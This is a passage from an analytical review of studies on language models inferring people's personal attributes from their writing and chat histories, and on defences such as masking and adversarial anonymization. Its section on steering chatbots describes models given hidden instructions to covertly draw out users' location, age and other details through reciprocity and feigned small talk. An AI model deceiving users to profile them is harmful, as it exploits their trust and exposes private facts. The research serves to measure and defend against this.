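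The comments had been public for years before GPT-4's training, so the model might have recognized them. To test this, Staab and colleagues took the 720 longest comments, gave each model the beginning of each comment, and compared its continuation with the real next 50 tokens. They read every continuation that closely resembled the original. The only matches were 13 web addresses, two well-known jokes, a calculation, a paragraph of law and a meme, all of which probably appear in many places online. They could not run the test on Anthropic's Claude models.

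This makes it unlikely that GPT-4 had memorized the comments word for word, but it could still have learned facts about particular users in some other form. The models received no usernames, though, so to use such facts they would have had to identify a user from the comments alone. Recalling a comment also would not by itself reveal a fact that the comment only hints at.

### Facts that no reader could see

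The main weakness of the experiment is that the researchers treated their own reading of the comments as the truth, without asking the 520 users anything. If the two readers found no clue to an attribute in a user's comments, they did not label it, so it was not tested.

Eight attributes for 520 people make 4,160 facts, and the 1,066 labels cover about a quarter of them. GPT-4's 85.5% accuracy applies only to that quarter. For the other facts, it may have inferred some from patterns too subtle for a human reader, or it may have guessed confidently and wrongly. Both possibilities matter to someone profiling a stranger, who doesn't know in advance which attributes the text reveals. Staab and colleagues also chose comments from 381 forums likely to contain personal information, such as those about particular cities. A random user's comments would probably have produced fewer labels.

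Shared stereotypes can also make a wrong guess count as correct. If the researchers and GPT-4 both assume that a woman wrote a comment about knitting, the guess counts as correct even if the author is a man. Agreement between the two researchers doesn't rule this out, because both may hold the same assumption.

For 51 labels, the researchers could not read the attribute from the comments alone and relied on the name of a forum, such as one for Houston. GPT-4 could not see the names but still inferred many of these attributes from the text. So it can sometimes find clues that careful readers miss, though 51 labels are too few to show how often.

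### Invented authors on an invented forum

Staab and colleagues did not release PersonalReddit because it would have exposed the people in it. Instead, they published 525 synthetic examples, each answering a single question, but these only loosely resemble real forum discussions. *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues, 2024) introduced a larger replacement, SynthPAI. It applies the idea behind PersonaChat to a forum, using language models instead of crowdworkers.

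GPT-4 first generated profiles of 300 fictional people, each with values for the eight attributes and a description of the person's writing style. A language model agent then played each person. When a new discussion opened, every agent decided whether the topic would interest its character. Those that joined took turns replying to earlier comments, favoring exchanges they were already part of, and checked each draft against the character's writing style before posting. Their instructions were to reflect the profile in their comments without stating the attributes. Some agents could disagree with others, because language models otherwise tend to agree with everyone.

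The result was 7,823 comments in 103 discussions, about 26 per profile. GPT-4 tagged the comments for attributes that a reader could infer, and a person reviewed every comment, corrected the tags and rated how hard each attribute was to infer. Yukhymenko and colleagues then combined the tags for each profile and kept only those that matched the assigned attributes, which left 1,110 labels.

The labels are more reliable than those of PersonalReddit because each one matches both a human reader's judgment and the assigned profile. But they still leave out facts that no reader could see. An attribute has no label if the reviewer missed it or got it wrong. The attributes that the reviewer got wrong are the more interesting omission, because they include cases where the text misled a person and might have misled a model too.

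The discarded labels also indicate how often human readers are wrong, since the reviewer's reading matched the assigned profile in only 83% of cases. GPT-4 agreed with 85.5% of the labels in PersonalReddit. If those labels were also right 83% of the time, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 68.5%, if it disagreed only with correct labels, to about 97.5%, if it disagreed only with wrong ones and gave the true answer each time. Real authors may be easier or harder to read than invented ones, so 83% is only a rough guide to how accurate the PersonalReddit labels are.

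Yukhymenko and colleagues showed 40 people a mixture of SynthPAI and Reddit comments, one at a time. The participants told them apart with 51.9% accuracy, barely better than chance, and judged 79% of the synthetic comments and 83% of the real ones to be human writing. This shows that single comments are convincing, but not that the clues in them are realistic. A real nurse may go months without mentioning work, while an agent given a nurse's profile is supposed to let it show. The writing styles were also generated by GPT-4, and another language model may recognize its version of a 60-year-old farmer's style more easily than a real farmer's.

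Comparing results on the two datasets is therefore a better test. Yukhymenko and colleagues ran 18 models on SynthPAI with the same method as in the Reddit experiment. Accuracy was about ten percentage points lower, but the models ranked in roughly the same order, and larger ones again did better. GPT-4 again scored highest, at 76%. One reason for the lower scores is that real users sometimes state their age or city outright, which the agents avoided. SynthPAI so far seems suitable for comparing models or methods, but less suitable for estimating how much a real person's posts reveal.

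### Newer models and larger systems

The table compares GPT-4's accuracy on the two datasets with results for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025. The GPT-5 figures come from *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025).

| Attribute | GPT-4, real Reddit users | GPT-4, SynthPAI | GPT-5, SynthPAI | GPT-5 as a team of agents, SynthPAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
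| Sex | 97.8% | 92.8% | 93.2% | 95.7% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% | 88.0% | 89.4% | 94.8% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% | 79.2% | 81.5% | 92.5% |
| Location | 86.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Age | 78.3% | 69.4% | 71.9% | 84.8% |
| Occupation | 71.6% | 73.9% | 78.2% | 97.5% |
| Education | 67.8% | 73.0% | 75.2% | 83.5% |
| Income | 62.5% | 66.7% | 68.4% | 78.9% |

With the Reddit experiment's method, GPT-5 was only 0.4 to 4.5 points better than GPT-4. The larger improvement came from AutoProfiler, a system by Du and colleagues that divides the work among four agents. One plans, one collects the user's posts, one looks for personal information in ten posts at a time, and one resolves contradictions. Du and colleagues argue that a model given a long, messy history at once overlooks small clues, and that reading it in batches prevents this.

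A later comparison in *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on that explanation. With GPT-4o on SynthPAI, the simple method scored 88.7% and AutoProfiler 88.3%. However, the comparison used different models from Du and colleagues, and its scoring also accepted less precise answers, such as the right region instead of the right city. If AutoProfiler's main advantage is giving more precise answers, lenient scoring would hide it.

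Scoring affects these results more than the choice of model does. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy on SynthPAI of 70.6% for GPT-4o and 67.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Khan and colleagues' figure for GPT-4o was 18 points higher. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which ran its main experiments on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2, reports 60.7%. The model identified the location correctly in 33% of cases, compared with 80% for GPT-4 two years earlier. DeepSeek-V3.2 is newer and generally stronger than GPT-4, so the difference probably lies in how Shen and colleagues prepared or scored the data.

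Scores were similar on synthetic examples in the style of PersonalReddit. Yan and colleagues report 71.2% for GPT-4o and 68.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Shen and colleagues report 65.0%. Nobody outside the original team can repeat the test on the real comments, so it is hard to say how much better newer models would do there. Only comparisons within a single paper mean much, and they show modest gains from newer models. Comparing scores across papers could easily mislead readers into thinking that models have become worse at profiling since 2023. These tests do not cover the several stronger models OpenAI has released since GPT-5.

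Khan and colleagues also used PANDORA, a collection of real Reddit posts that avoids the main weakness of PersonalReddit. Its labels are self-reported, so they don't depend on what a reader could infer from the comments. They come from flair, a short tag that users choose to display next to their names and that sometimes gives their age and sex. Khan and colleagues selected 208 users with 93,591 comments and filtered out comments that directly disclosed these attributes.

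The simple method of giving GPT-4o a user's whole history at once got 92.1% of the ages and sexes right, though it failed completely for seven users whose histories were too long for it. AutoProfiler finished only 144 of the 208 users. Among the users that every method finished, it scored 82.2%, compared with 94.8% for the simple method. This contradicts the claim that long, messy histories require a team of agents. The result is more credible because Khan and colleagues were promoting their own system, which the simple method also beat. The 92.1% may overstate how well the method works in general, because an age range counted as correct if it included the true age, and people who display their age and sex may also write more openly about themselves.

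The paper's own system, GraphProfiler, was right in 84.6% of cases. It turns each post into a network of linked facts and records which post each fact came from, so it also shows where the clues are. For a typical user, it based its answer on about 3% of the posts. When GPT-4o was given only those posts, it was right 51.9% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the same number of randomly chosen posts. A coin toss would get sex right half the time, so with the random posts the model must usually have declined to answer. The best clues are thus concentrated in a few posts, but the rest of the history still helps, since accuracy was about 33 percentage points lower without it.

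### Chatbots that steer the conversation

An adversary who runs a chatbot can prompt users for clues instead of relying on what they happened to mention in old posts. In the setting Staab and colleagues describe, the chatbot has a public task, such as giving travel advice, and a hidden task of learning about the user. It keeps private notes on what it has inferred so far and chooses its next remark to fill the gaps. For example, to find out where someone lives, it might complain about the traffic in its own imaginary city and ask how theirs compares.

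Staab and colleagues considered it unethical to try this on unsuspecting people, so they had GPT-4 play both roles. One copy tried to find out the other's location, age and sex during a friendly chat. The other played one of 20 invented people and was instructed not to reveal these facts directly. Over 224 conversations, the first guess was right 59.2% of the time. Accuracy was 60.3% for location, 49.6% for age and 67.9% for sex.

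The result for location is striking, since there are thousands of cities to choose from. The result for sex is much weaker, because random guessing would be right half the time. The simulation also favored the attacker by instructing the invented users to let their profile show strongly in what they wrote, though without stating it plainly. Real people have no such instruction, but they also have no reason to hide their city from a chatbot that seems harmless. The experiment can't show how much the steering contributed, because it had no comparison with chatbots that didn't steer.

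Ordinary chatbots also learn about their users over time. Seki (2026), in *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems*, asked 15 ChatGPT subscribers in Japan to have GPT-5.2 list what it had inferred about them. They rated 72% of the inferences at least five out of six for accuracy. This is weak evidence because the sample is tiny and some of the inferences were about personality and values, where people tend to accept vague descriptions as true of themselves. The model never declined to describe personality or values, but it declined to guess the gender of six participants and the place of origin of seven.

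### What real people tell a chatbot

Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, ran a randomized trial with 502 people. They built 12 chatbots by combining four strategies with three open models, and assigned each participant to one. Participants could talk about anything. They knew only that the study was about their experience with a chatbot, and learned its real purpose afterwards, when they could withdraw their data.

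The benign chatbot only chatted. The direct one asked for personal information in every reply. The user-benefit chatbot answered the user's request before asking for personal information. The reciprocal one also offered sympathy, told short stories about other people's similar experiences and assured users that the conversation was confidential. All the strategies consisted only of written instructions to the model, so an adversary could do the same without any programming on the many platforms that let people publish custom chatbots.

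A second program counted the pieces of personal information in each conversation, such as names, ages and health conditions. Its counts matched well with those of a researcher who checked 60 conversations by hand. The last column of the table covers 40 people who admitted giving false information and whose answers contradicted what they had told the recruitment platform.

| Chatbot | Personal information disclosed | Confirmed cases of false information |
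|---|---|---|
| Benign | Almost none | 3 |
| Reciprocal | Significantly more than benign | 4 |
| Direct | Most | 16 |
| User-benefit | Most, about the same as direct | 17 |

The direct and user-benefit chatbots collected the most information, but users noticed what they were doing and rated them as a greater privacy risk. Many gave false or vague answers, and one participant felt interrogated. The reciprocal chatbot collected less, but users trusted it as much as the benign one and rarely lied to it. Zhan and colleagues conclude that it was the most effective, which is reasonable if the adversary needs true answers or wants the user to come back. Nobody knows how much of the other two chatbots' lead in raw counts would remain without the false answers.

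The largest model, Llama 3 70B, obtained significantly more information than the two smaller ones. It often put several questions in one message, so participants noticed that it asked for too much, but they did not trust it less. Mistral 7B obtained the least, mainly because it tended to stop following its hidden instructions after two or three exchanges. Stronger models follow long instructions more reliably, so this is probably less of a problem now.

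Zhan and colleagues also tried an ordinary web form, which offered a more personalized chat in exchange for personal data. Only 24% of people disclosed anything on the form, compared with more than 90% of those who talked to a chatbot that asked for personal data. 6% filled in every field of the form, while more than 80% of the chatbot users responded to every request. Part of the gap may be because the form was optional, whereas participants had to chat to complete the study, and because ignoring a question is more awkward in a conversation than on a form.

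In the trial, Zhan and colleagues counted what people said about themselves, while in the simulation, Staab and colleagues tested what a model could infer from hints. A participant who mentions waiting for a tram after a night shift has disclosed little by the trial's count, but a model could infer a city and an occupation. The trial therefore probably understates what the operator of such a chatbot would learn. A full test would have real users talk to a steering chatbot and then check its guesses against their answers, but neither study did this.

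A second trial let the chatbot change its strategy during the conversation. *Power of Words* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the makers of PersonaChat) had the chatbot estimate how willing a user was to share information and how precise their answers were, choose a strategy to match, and reword any message that seemed intrusive. It obtained the specific information it targeted in 73.3% of cases. Chatbots that used none of the strategies still obtained some private information in 54.8% of cases. The 84 participants did not detect the manipulation, and rated the manipulative chatbots as more empathetic and trustworthy. This fits the larger trial's finding about reciprocity, although the success rates are not comparable because the two teams measured different things.

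Companies could use the same techniques openly. *Towards Proactive Information Probing* (2026) presents a customer-service chatbot that answers a customer's question while drawing out information the company wants. It was tested with only six people, who played customers, asked questions the researchers supplied, and chose which of the chatbot's questions to answer. Technically, the chatbot differs little from the user-benefit chatbot in the trial by Zhan and colleagues, which helped people first and then asked about them.

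## Tests on real people: demographics, politics, personality and health

Most of the scores reported so far come from invented speakers or from real ones whose attributes a reader guessed. Measuring how often a model is right about real people requires both their writing and their own survey answers. Collecting these takes consent, payment and care with sensitive data, so such studies are rarer. Their scores are mostly lower than those on persona data and vary widely between attributes.

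### A thousand ChatGPT histories

The study by Zaman and Garimella, which supplied the gender scores used earlier to explain weighted F1, is a large test of this kind. In February 2026, they paid workers on Clickworker, a marketplace for small online jobs, to donate their complete ChatGPT histories. The analysis covered 1,057 people in India (456), Nigeria (206), Brazil (205) and Pakistan (190). Participants gave their age and country in a survey, and their gender came from the platform's records.

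Zaman and Garimella first had Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, flag every message in which users described themselves, for example as a single mother. They removed those messages and had the same model guess each user's country, gender and age bracket from the rest. The model guessed first from the oldest 5% of a user's history, then from the oldest 10%, and so on up to the whole history. The table gives weighted F1.

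| Attribute | Always the most common answer | Trained classifier | Llama, first 5% | Llama, whole history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Age (four brackets) | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.51 |

The trained classifier learned from other participants' word counts, style and topics. On age, it did almost as well as Llama.

For country, 0.26 is too low a baseline. Many Brazilians write to ChatGPT in Portuguese, and removing self-descriptions doesn't change the language. If all the Brazilian users wrote in Portuguese, a program that labeled Portuguese writers as Brazilian and everyone else as Indian would score about 0.49. Llama's 0.86 is still well above that, but some of the difference may come from users who mentioned their city. The filter's instructions covered age, gender, family role, religion and ethnic background, but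 not residence, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the team also removed place names.

On average, the first 5% of a history was a few dozen messages. By weighted F1, those messages supplied about three quarters of the model's gain over the baseline for country and four fifths for gender. By plain accuracy, they supplied only about two fifths of the gain for country. The model was right for 59% of users after the first 5% and for 81% after the whole history, while always answering "India" would be right for 43%. Weighted F1 is more lenient because a wrong guess of "United States" lowers the recall for one of the four countries but not the precision for any of them.

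Neplenbroek and colleagues had found that models infer little about a user from a single conversation, which left open whether a long history would reveal much more. For age, it revealed only slightly more, with macro F1 rising from 0.33 after the first 5% of the history to 0.38 after all of it. But Llama 3.3 may have been bad at using long histories. It identified 94% of the Brazilians from the first quarter of their messages and only 81% from all of them, although the extra messages should have helped. It is also well behind current models, which would probably do better.

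### Who was misread

The model labeled 165 of the 360 women as men, but only 56 of the 697 men as women. It missed a quarter of the Nigerians, almost half of the Pakistanis and all 59 people aged 45 or over.

Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the model's explanations for its guesses and found four recurring assumptions. The model took technical topics as a sign of a man, technical skill as a sign of a Westerner, fluent English as a sign of an American, and modern interests as a sign of youth. A model's explanation is not always the real reason for its answer, but the errors fit these assumptions. For instance, the model placed older users who asked about 3D modeling software in younger age brackets.

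Their claim that the model mistook half of the Pakistanis and a quarter of the Nigerians for Americans or Britons is too strong. The model misclassified 140 people from those two countries, but it labeled only 113 people from all four countries as American or British. The precision for India implies that it also labeled roughly 60 people from the other countries as Indian. Many were probably Pakistanis, since spoken Urdu and Hindi are very similar. Still, more than half of the 200 errors on country were "American or British" labels.

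### Chat, search and video histories compared

Companies have long inferred personal attributes from what people search for and watch. To compare these sources, Zaman and Garimella had 212 of the Indian participants also donate their Google and YouTube histories and answer more questions about themselves. The table again gives weighted F1.

| Attribute | ChatGPT | YouTube searches | Google searches | YouTube videos watched |
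|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Age bracket | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Education | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Religion | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Vote in the 2024 election | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Monthly income | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.51 |

With 212 people, a difference of a few hundredths means little, so the four sources are about equally good for gender. ChatGPT histories are more clearly ahead for age and voting, at least compared with the videos people watched. The makeup of the sample implies a majority baseline of 0.74 for gender and 0.22 for age. Zaman and Garimella report no baseline for the other four attributes, which makes it hard to say how much the model inferred.

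The model identified none of the 18 people aged 45 or over from any of the four sources. This suggests the failure comes from the model's assumptions rather than from anything particular about how older people use ChatGPT.

### Religion

The missing baseline matters most for religion. About 80% of people in India are Hindu. If the same was true of the participants, always answering "Hindu" would score 0.71, the same score the model got from ChatGPT histories. The 0.83 from YouTube searches is more convincing, but much of it seems to come from searches for prayers and scriptures. Someone who searches for how to perform namaz, the Muslim prayer, has almost stated their religion. The model also used less direct clues, such as whether a person typed in Urdu or Hindi script and watched Pakistani or Indian dramas.

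There is little other evidence on religion. PersonalReddit and SynthPAI, the two main datasets for author profiling, do not include it among their eight attributes. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) had four models describe imaginary people, most of whom were Christian or unaffiliated. Hindus, Jews and Muslims were rare or absent in most demographic groups. The experiment measured the models' default assumptions rather than their ability to infer religion from a text, but a model with such defaults could easily miss a Hindu or Muslim user whose messages contain only weak clues.

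### Politics

*LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B could tell American Democrats from Republicans. The first source was Debate.org, a site where users could list their party. It provided 22,265 arguments by 3,511 people who had named one of the two parties, about half for each.

Reddit users do not list a party, so the team labeled 1,000 people as conservative because their comments were well received in a conservative forum, and 1,000 as Democratic because theirs were well received in a Democratic one. The models saw only what these people had written in other forums. When five annotators read samples of the comments, their majority vote matched the label for 92% of users. The labels are therefore reasonable, though less reliable than a person's own answer.

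GPT-4o could infer little from a single text. Its macro F1 was 0.65 on Debate.org and 0.62 on Reddit, compared with about 0.5 for a coin toss. The best classifiers trained on labeled texts scored 0.61 and 0.58, so GPT-4o's main advantage on single texts was that it needed no labeled texts for training.

Lee and colleagues did much better by combining the guesses from a person's texts. They had the models rate their confidence in each guess from 1 to 5. GPT-4o's least confident guesses were no better than chance, while its most confident ones scored above 0.8. The method that usually worked best keeps only the guesses with a user's highest confidence rating and takes a majority vote among them. Suppose a model reads five texts by one person and guesses "Democrat" three times with a confidence of 2 and "Republican" twice with a confidence of 5. A simple vote gives "Democrat", but this method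 gives "Republican".

| Source | One non-political text | All of a user's non-political texts | All of a user's political texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate.org | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Reddit | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

These are GPT-4o's scores, with the confidence method in the last two columns. Combining texts helped more on Reddit than on Debate.org, probably because each person had more of them, about 23 on average compared with six. Each Reddit text contained all of a person's comments in one forum.

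Some of these "non-political" texts were about political issues, such as abortion, which appeared under health, and the minimum wage, which appeared under economics. On Debate.org, the models inferred a person's party almost as well from arguments about religion as from arguments about politics (0.74 compared with 0.75), and less well from arguments about sports, music, fashion and films. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the test after removing every text that a classifier judged to be possibly political, and the models still did well. Some of the remaining clues are cultural. For example, GPT-4o was more confident when a text about cars mentioned Tesla or a text about music mentioned Taylor Swift.

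The scores probably overstate how well models would infer party support among the general public. People who list their party on a debating site, or win approval in a partisan forum, are likely to have stronger views than most. The test also left out independents and people who support neither party, all of whom a model would misclassify if it had to choose between two parties.

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 US college students send an average of 90 queries each to a chatbot running GPT-4.1 Mini over two weeks. GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 then each read every student's history and wrote up to 100 words about the student's political views. Students rated GPT-4.1 Mini's account at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in 45%. The models sometimes declined to guess, far more often for politics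 than for personality.

Nobody tested how students would rate an account of someone else's views, so these figures have no baseline. Of the 38 students, 17 called themselves liberal or very liberal, 10 moderate, and 11 conservative or very conservative. A single paragraph describing a moderate who leans liberal might have satisfied most of the 27 liberals and moderates, who make up 71% of the group.

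One result suggests that the ratings reflect more than that. Students who found the account more accurate also got explanations of policy that matched their views more closely when the model had the history. But the students rated both the accounts and the explanations, so part of this link could come from some students rating both generously.

### Personality

Psychologists often describe personality by the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability. Researchers usually check predictions of these traits against questionnaires in which people describe themselves. The answers are less exact than answers to a survey question about age, because people misjudge themselves and may answer differently a month later, so even a perfect judge of personality could not match them every time.

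Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, collected 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 people. The participants lived in the United States and the United Kingdom and took a standard psychological test, according to *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026), a news report on the study. The researchers trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to sort users into three classes for each personality trait. Its highest accuracy was 61%. Agreeableness and emotional stability were the easiest traits to infer, and conscientiousness was the hardest. Longer chat histories improved accuracy.

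The most striking figure is for extraversion in conversations about relationships and personal reflection, where accuracy was 44% above the baseline in relative terms. If the baseline was one third, as it would be with three equal classes, accuracy was about 48%. This is also one of the better results among many combinations of trait and topic, so it probably owes something to luck. Cögendez and colleagues report beating random guessing only in "multiple cases".

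Other studies report the correlation, r, between the model's scores and the questionnaire's. It is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in people's questionnaire scores that the model's scores account for. *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the last 200 Facebook status updates from each of 1,000 people who had answered 100 questions about themselves. The average correlation was 0.29, which means the models' scores accounted for about 8% of the variation.

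How well a chatbot infers personality from a conversation depends heavily on its instructions. Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, tested a chatbot based on GPT-4. When they instructed it to draw out relevant information, the average correlation between inferred and measured personality was 0.44, which accounts for about 20% of the differences between people. When they instructed it to focus more on natural conversation, the correlation fell to 0.22, or about 5%. Users did not find the probing chatbot less pleasant. Similarly, people in Zhan and colleagues' trial trusted the reciprocal chatbot no less than the benign one.

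Models also do better when people talk about themselves. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues had models score spontaneous streams of thought and daily video diaries, and the scores agreed with people's descriptions of themselves. But *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) reports correlations of about zero for whether a person "is outgoing", and that models tended to choose extreme answers more often than people do.

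Requests for information may contain few clues to personality. *Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking* (2026) found that people's traits did not reliably predict how many questions they asked, how much they wrote or how long they spent on a search conversation.

### Conversations about mental health

Health is harder to test, because few people would donate their conversations along with their medical details. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) graded the health information in ChatGPT logs by how much it could help identify someone. This measures what users disclose rather than what a model can infer.

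*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026) combined real people's attributes with invented conversations. The study took 240 profiles from the National Health Interview Survey, a US government survey. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 played each respondent in a chat about mental health, with instructions to treat personal information as private. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 played the chatbot without seeing the profile. GPT-5.4 then read the finished conversation and made up to three guesses for each of 21 attributes, including age, occupation, depression and counseling. The study checked these guesses against the survey answers.

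The model found evidence for nine of the 21 attributes in an average conversation, and its first guess for these was right 76.5% of the time. That is 6.9 correct attributes per conversation, or 8.5 if all three guesses count. In its best conversation, it got 15 attributes right within three guesses, 11 of them on the first. The model inferred that the person in that conversation was a married 43-year-old medical practitioner with a child, anxiety and depression, who had received counseling in the past year but was no longer in it.

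Wang and colleagues emphasize that 239 of the 240 conversations exposed at least one of six sensitive attributes and that 45% exposed all six. Both figures count an attribute as exposed if any of the model's three guesses is correct, which means little for attributes with few possible answers. Counseling has two possible answers and the survey's distress scale has three, so the model may get either right just by guessing every option.

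First guesses on the distress scale are better evidence, because the paper gives no baseline for most other attributes. Chance accuracy on this scale was about 33%, since the team had chosen 80 people from each level, and the first guesses were right 65% of the time. Exposure barely depended on how distressed the person was, and only weakly on the length of the conversation.

The study's most useful result for judging persona data comes from comparing invented conversations with HOPE, a collection of transcripts from real counseling sessions. GPT-5.4 found evidence for 9.0 attributes in the invented conversations and 9.1 in the real ones, but the attributes were different.

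| Attribute | Evidence found in invented chats | Evidence found in real sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health conditions | 98% | 58% |
| Severity of depression | 86% | 27% |
| Occupation | 45% | 26% |
| Age | 47% | 88% |
| Education | 28% | 60% |
| Sex | 25% | 86% |

A model playing a distressed person talks about distress, while real clients mention symptoms more gradually and reveal their age and sex in passing, for example when they talk about their families.

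HOPE has no answer key, so nobody can check the guesses about its speakers. A rough estimate assumes that GPT-5.4 would be as accurate for each attribute as it was in the invented chats, and adjusts for how often each attribute comes up in real sessions. The number of correct first guesses would hardly change, from 6.9 to about 7.1, but correct guesses about health would drop from 4.5 to 3.2, while those about demographics would rise from 2.4 to 3.9. A face-to-face session also differs from a chat with a machine, so this estimate is a better guide to the direction of the error than to its size.

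### How persona data distorts the score

Invented speakers tend to bring up the traits that their instructions emphasize. In PersonaChat, 44% of the workers' messages revealed something from a persona of about five lines. In the real ChatGPT histories, Zaman and Garimella found personal information in 34.5% of messages, but this count is broad because they told the model to assume that whatever users ask about concerns the users themselves. Only about one message in 200 revealed an age, and one in 1,100 a gender. Persona data therefore makes assigned traits too easy to infer per message, but it makes inference too hard for facts that real people let slip and the instructions don't emphasize, such as sex in the counseling comparison.

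Length has the opposite effect. A PersonaChat speaker writes six to eight messages, while the donated ChatGPT histories averaged roughly a thousand. Even if each message reveals less, a complete history offers many more chances to find a clue. Combining Reddit posts, for example, improved inferences about politics. A score from a short invented conversation may therefore understate what a chatbot operator could learn.

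Scores on PersonalReddit and SynthPAI are also higher because their answer keys include only attributes that a human reader could see in the text, while a survey covers everyone, including people who left no clues. GPT-4 got 93% of the sex labels right in SynthPAI. Llama 3.3 got 76% right in the ChatGPT histories, where always answering "male" would have been right for 66%. The models and texts differ too, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the answer key alone.

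Another likely cause is that invented people resemble stereotypes. When a language model plays a woman, it draws on much the same associations that another model uses to guess her sex. The role-played users in the study by Chen and colleagues were so typical of their groups that probes identified their sex 94% of the time. Real women also discuss topics stereotypically linked to men, such as programming and finance, with ChatGPT, and Llama identified only half of the women in the donated histories.

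### Base rates

A persona corpus also lacks real base rates, meaning the actual share of each group in the population. Its designers choose the shares, often to get enough examples of each group. Suppose that a model recognizes 80% of the members of a religious minority and wrongly assigns 10% of everyone else to it. In a corpus where half of the speakers belong to the minority, 89% of the people it labels as members really are. In a country where 2% belong, the figure is only 14%:

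(0.80 × 0.02) / (0.80 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.98) ≈ 0.14

Accuracy alone is misleading here, because it rises from 85% in the balanced corpus to 90% in the country. Six out of seven people on an adversary's list of suspected members would not actually be members.

The tests on real attributes have this problem too. Lee and colleagues used equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and Wang and colleagues drew a third of their profiles from people with serious psychological distress, who are a small minority of the population. A guess that someone is seriously distressed would be wrong much more often among ordinary chatbot users than in that study.

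### Right for the wrong reason

When a person does fit a stereotype, a correct guess may show only that the model applied the stereotype. *LEX-EC* (2026), a study of personality guesses, gives the example of a student in an online course whose introduction described a job, evening studies and an interest in the subject. The model guessed low extraversion because the post contained no "social or outgoing language". The guess was right, but an outgoing student might introduce themselves the same way.

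Llama's guesses about gender may work similarly. It correctly identified 89% of the men and half of the women. A program that answered "male" for anyone who discussed technical subjects and "female" for everyone else would get the same result if 89% of the men and half of the women discussed them. The scores are therefore not enough to tell whether Llama did anything more sophisticated.

A correct guess exposes a person whatever the reason behind it. But a model that relies only on the stereotype would give the same answer about everyone who asks about Linux, so its accuracy depends on how many of them fit. Scoring people who fit the stereotype separately from those who don't is one way to check for this. The model guessed the wrong age bracket for all 59 participants aged 45 or over, and Zaman and Garimella describe it as placing them in younger brackets because of their modern interests.

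Persona data could make this test easier, because its designers can assign traits that don't fit stereotypes. They could give the same technical questions to invented men and women and see whether the model can still tell them apart. Such a corpus would help test whether models use any clue besides the topic, but it would be poor evidence of how accurate they are about real people.

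## Rewriting text and other defences

People can limit what a model infers about them by changing a text before they post or send it. Standard tools blank out names, places and dates. This protects facts the writer stated, but it often leaves the clues a model uses to infer facts the writer didn't state.

In 2023, Staab and colleagues ran their dataset of Reddit comments through one such tool, Microsoft's Azure Language Service. It replaced every location, organization, event, date, age, number and person it detected with asterisks, including words like "husband". GPT-4 still inferred location with about 55% accuracy, down from about 86%. The table covers five attributes that the tool should hide (location, age, occupation, place of birth and income), sorted by how hard the researchers had found them to infer.

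| Hardness | GPT-4, original comments | GPT-4, masked comments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (more or less stated) | 85% | 44% |
| 2 | 78% | 59% |
| 3 | 78% | 64% |
| 4 | 84% | 53% |
| 5 | 69% | 62% |

Masking helped most with stated facts. It also helped at level 4, where the clue is often the name of something local, such as an event, and the tool can recognize it. At level 5, the difference was a single answer out of 13. In one example, a commenter mentions walking over to see the "left shark" live after final exams. A dancer in a shark costume became famous under that name at the 2015 Super Bowl in Glendale, Arizona, so the comment reveals a city without naming any place.

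### Guessing and rewriting in a loop

A language model can look for such clues itself. In *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024) put two models in a loop, a method they call adversarial anonymization. The first model guesses the author's attributes and explains which clues led to each guess. The second rewrites those passages. The first then tries again on the new version, and the loop stops when it can't infer anything more or after a fixed number of rounds. Neither model sees earlier versions, so each guess relies only on what is still in the text.

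Suppose Ingrid Solberg, the invented nurse in Bergen, wants to hide her city, job and sex. The loop might go like this:

| Version | Text | What the first model guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Original | My husband and I missed Bybanen again after my night shift on the ward, and it's been raining for weeks. | Bergen (Bybanen), hospital worker (night shift, ward), probably a woman (husband) |
| After round 1 | My partner and I missed the tram again after my night shift on the ward, and it's been raining for weeks. | Hospital worker, perhaps in a rainy city with trams |
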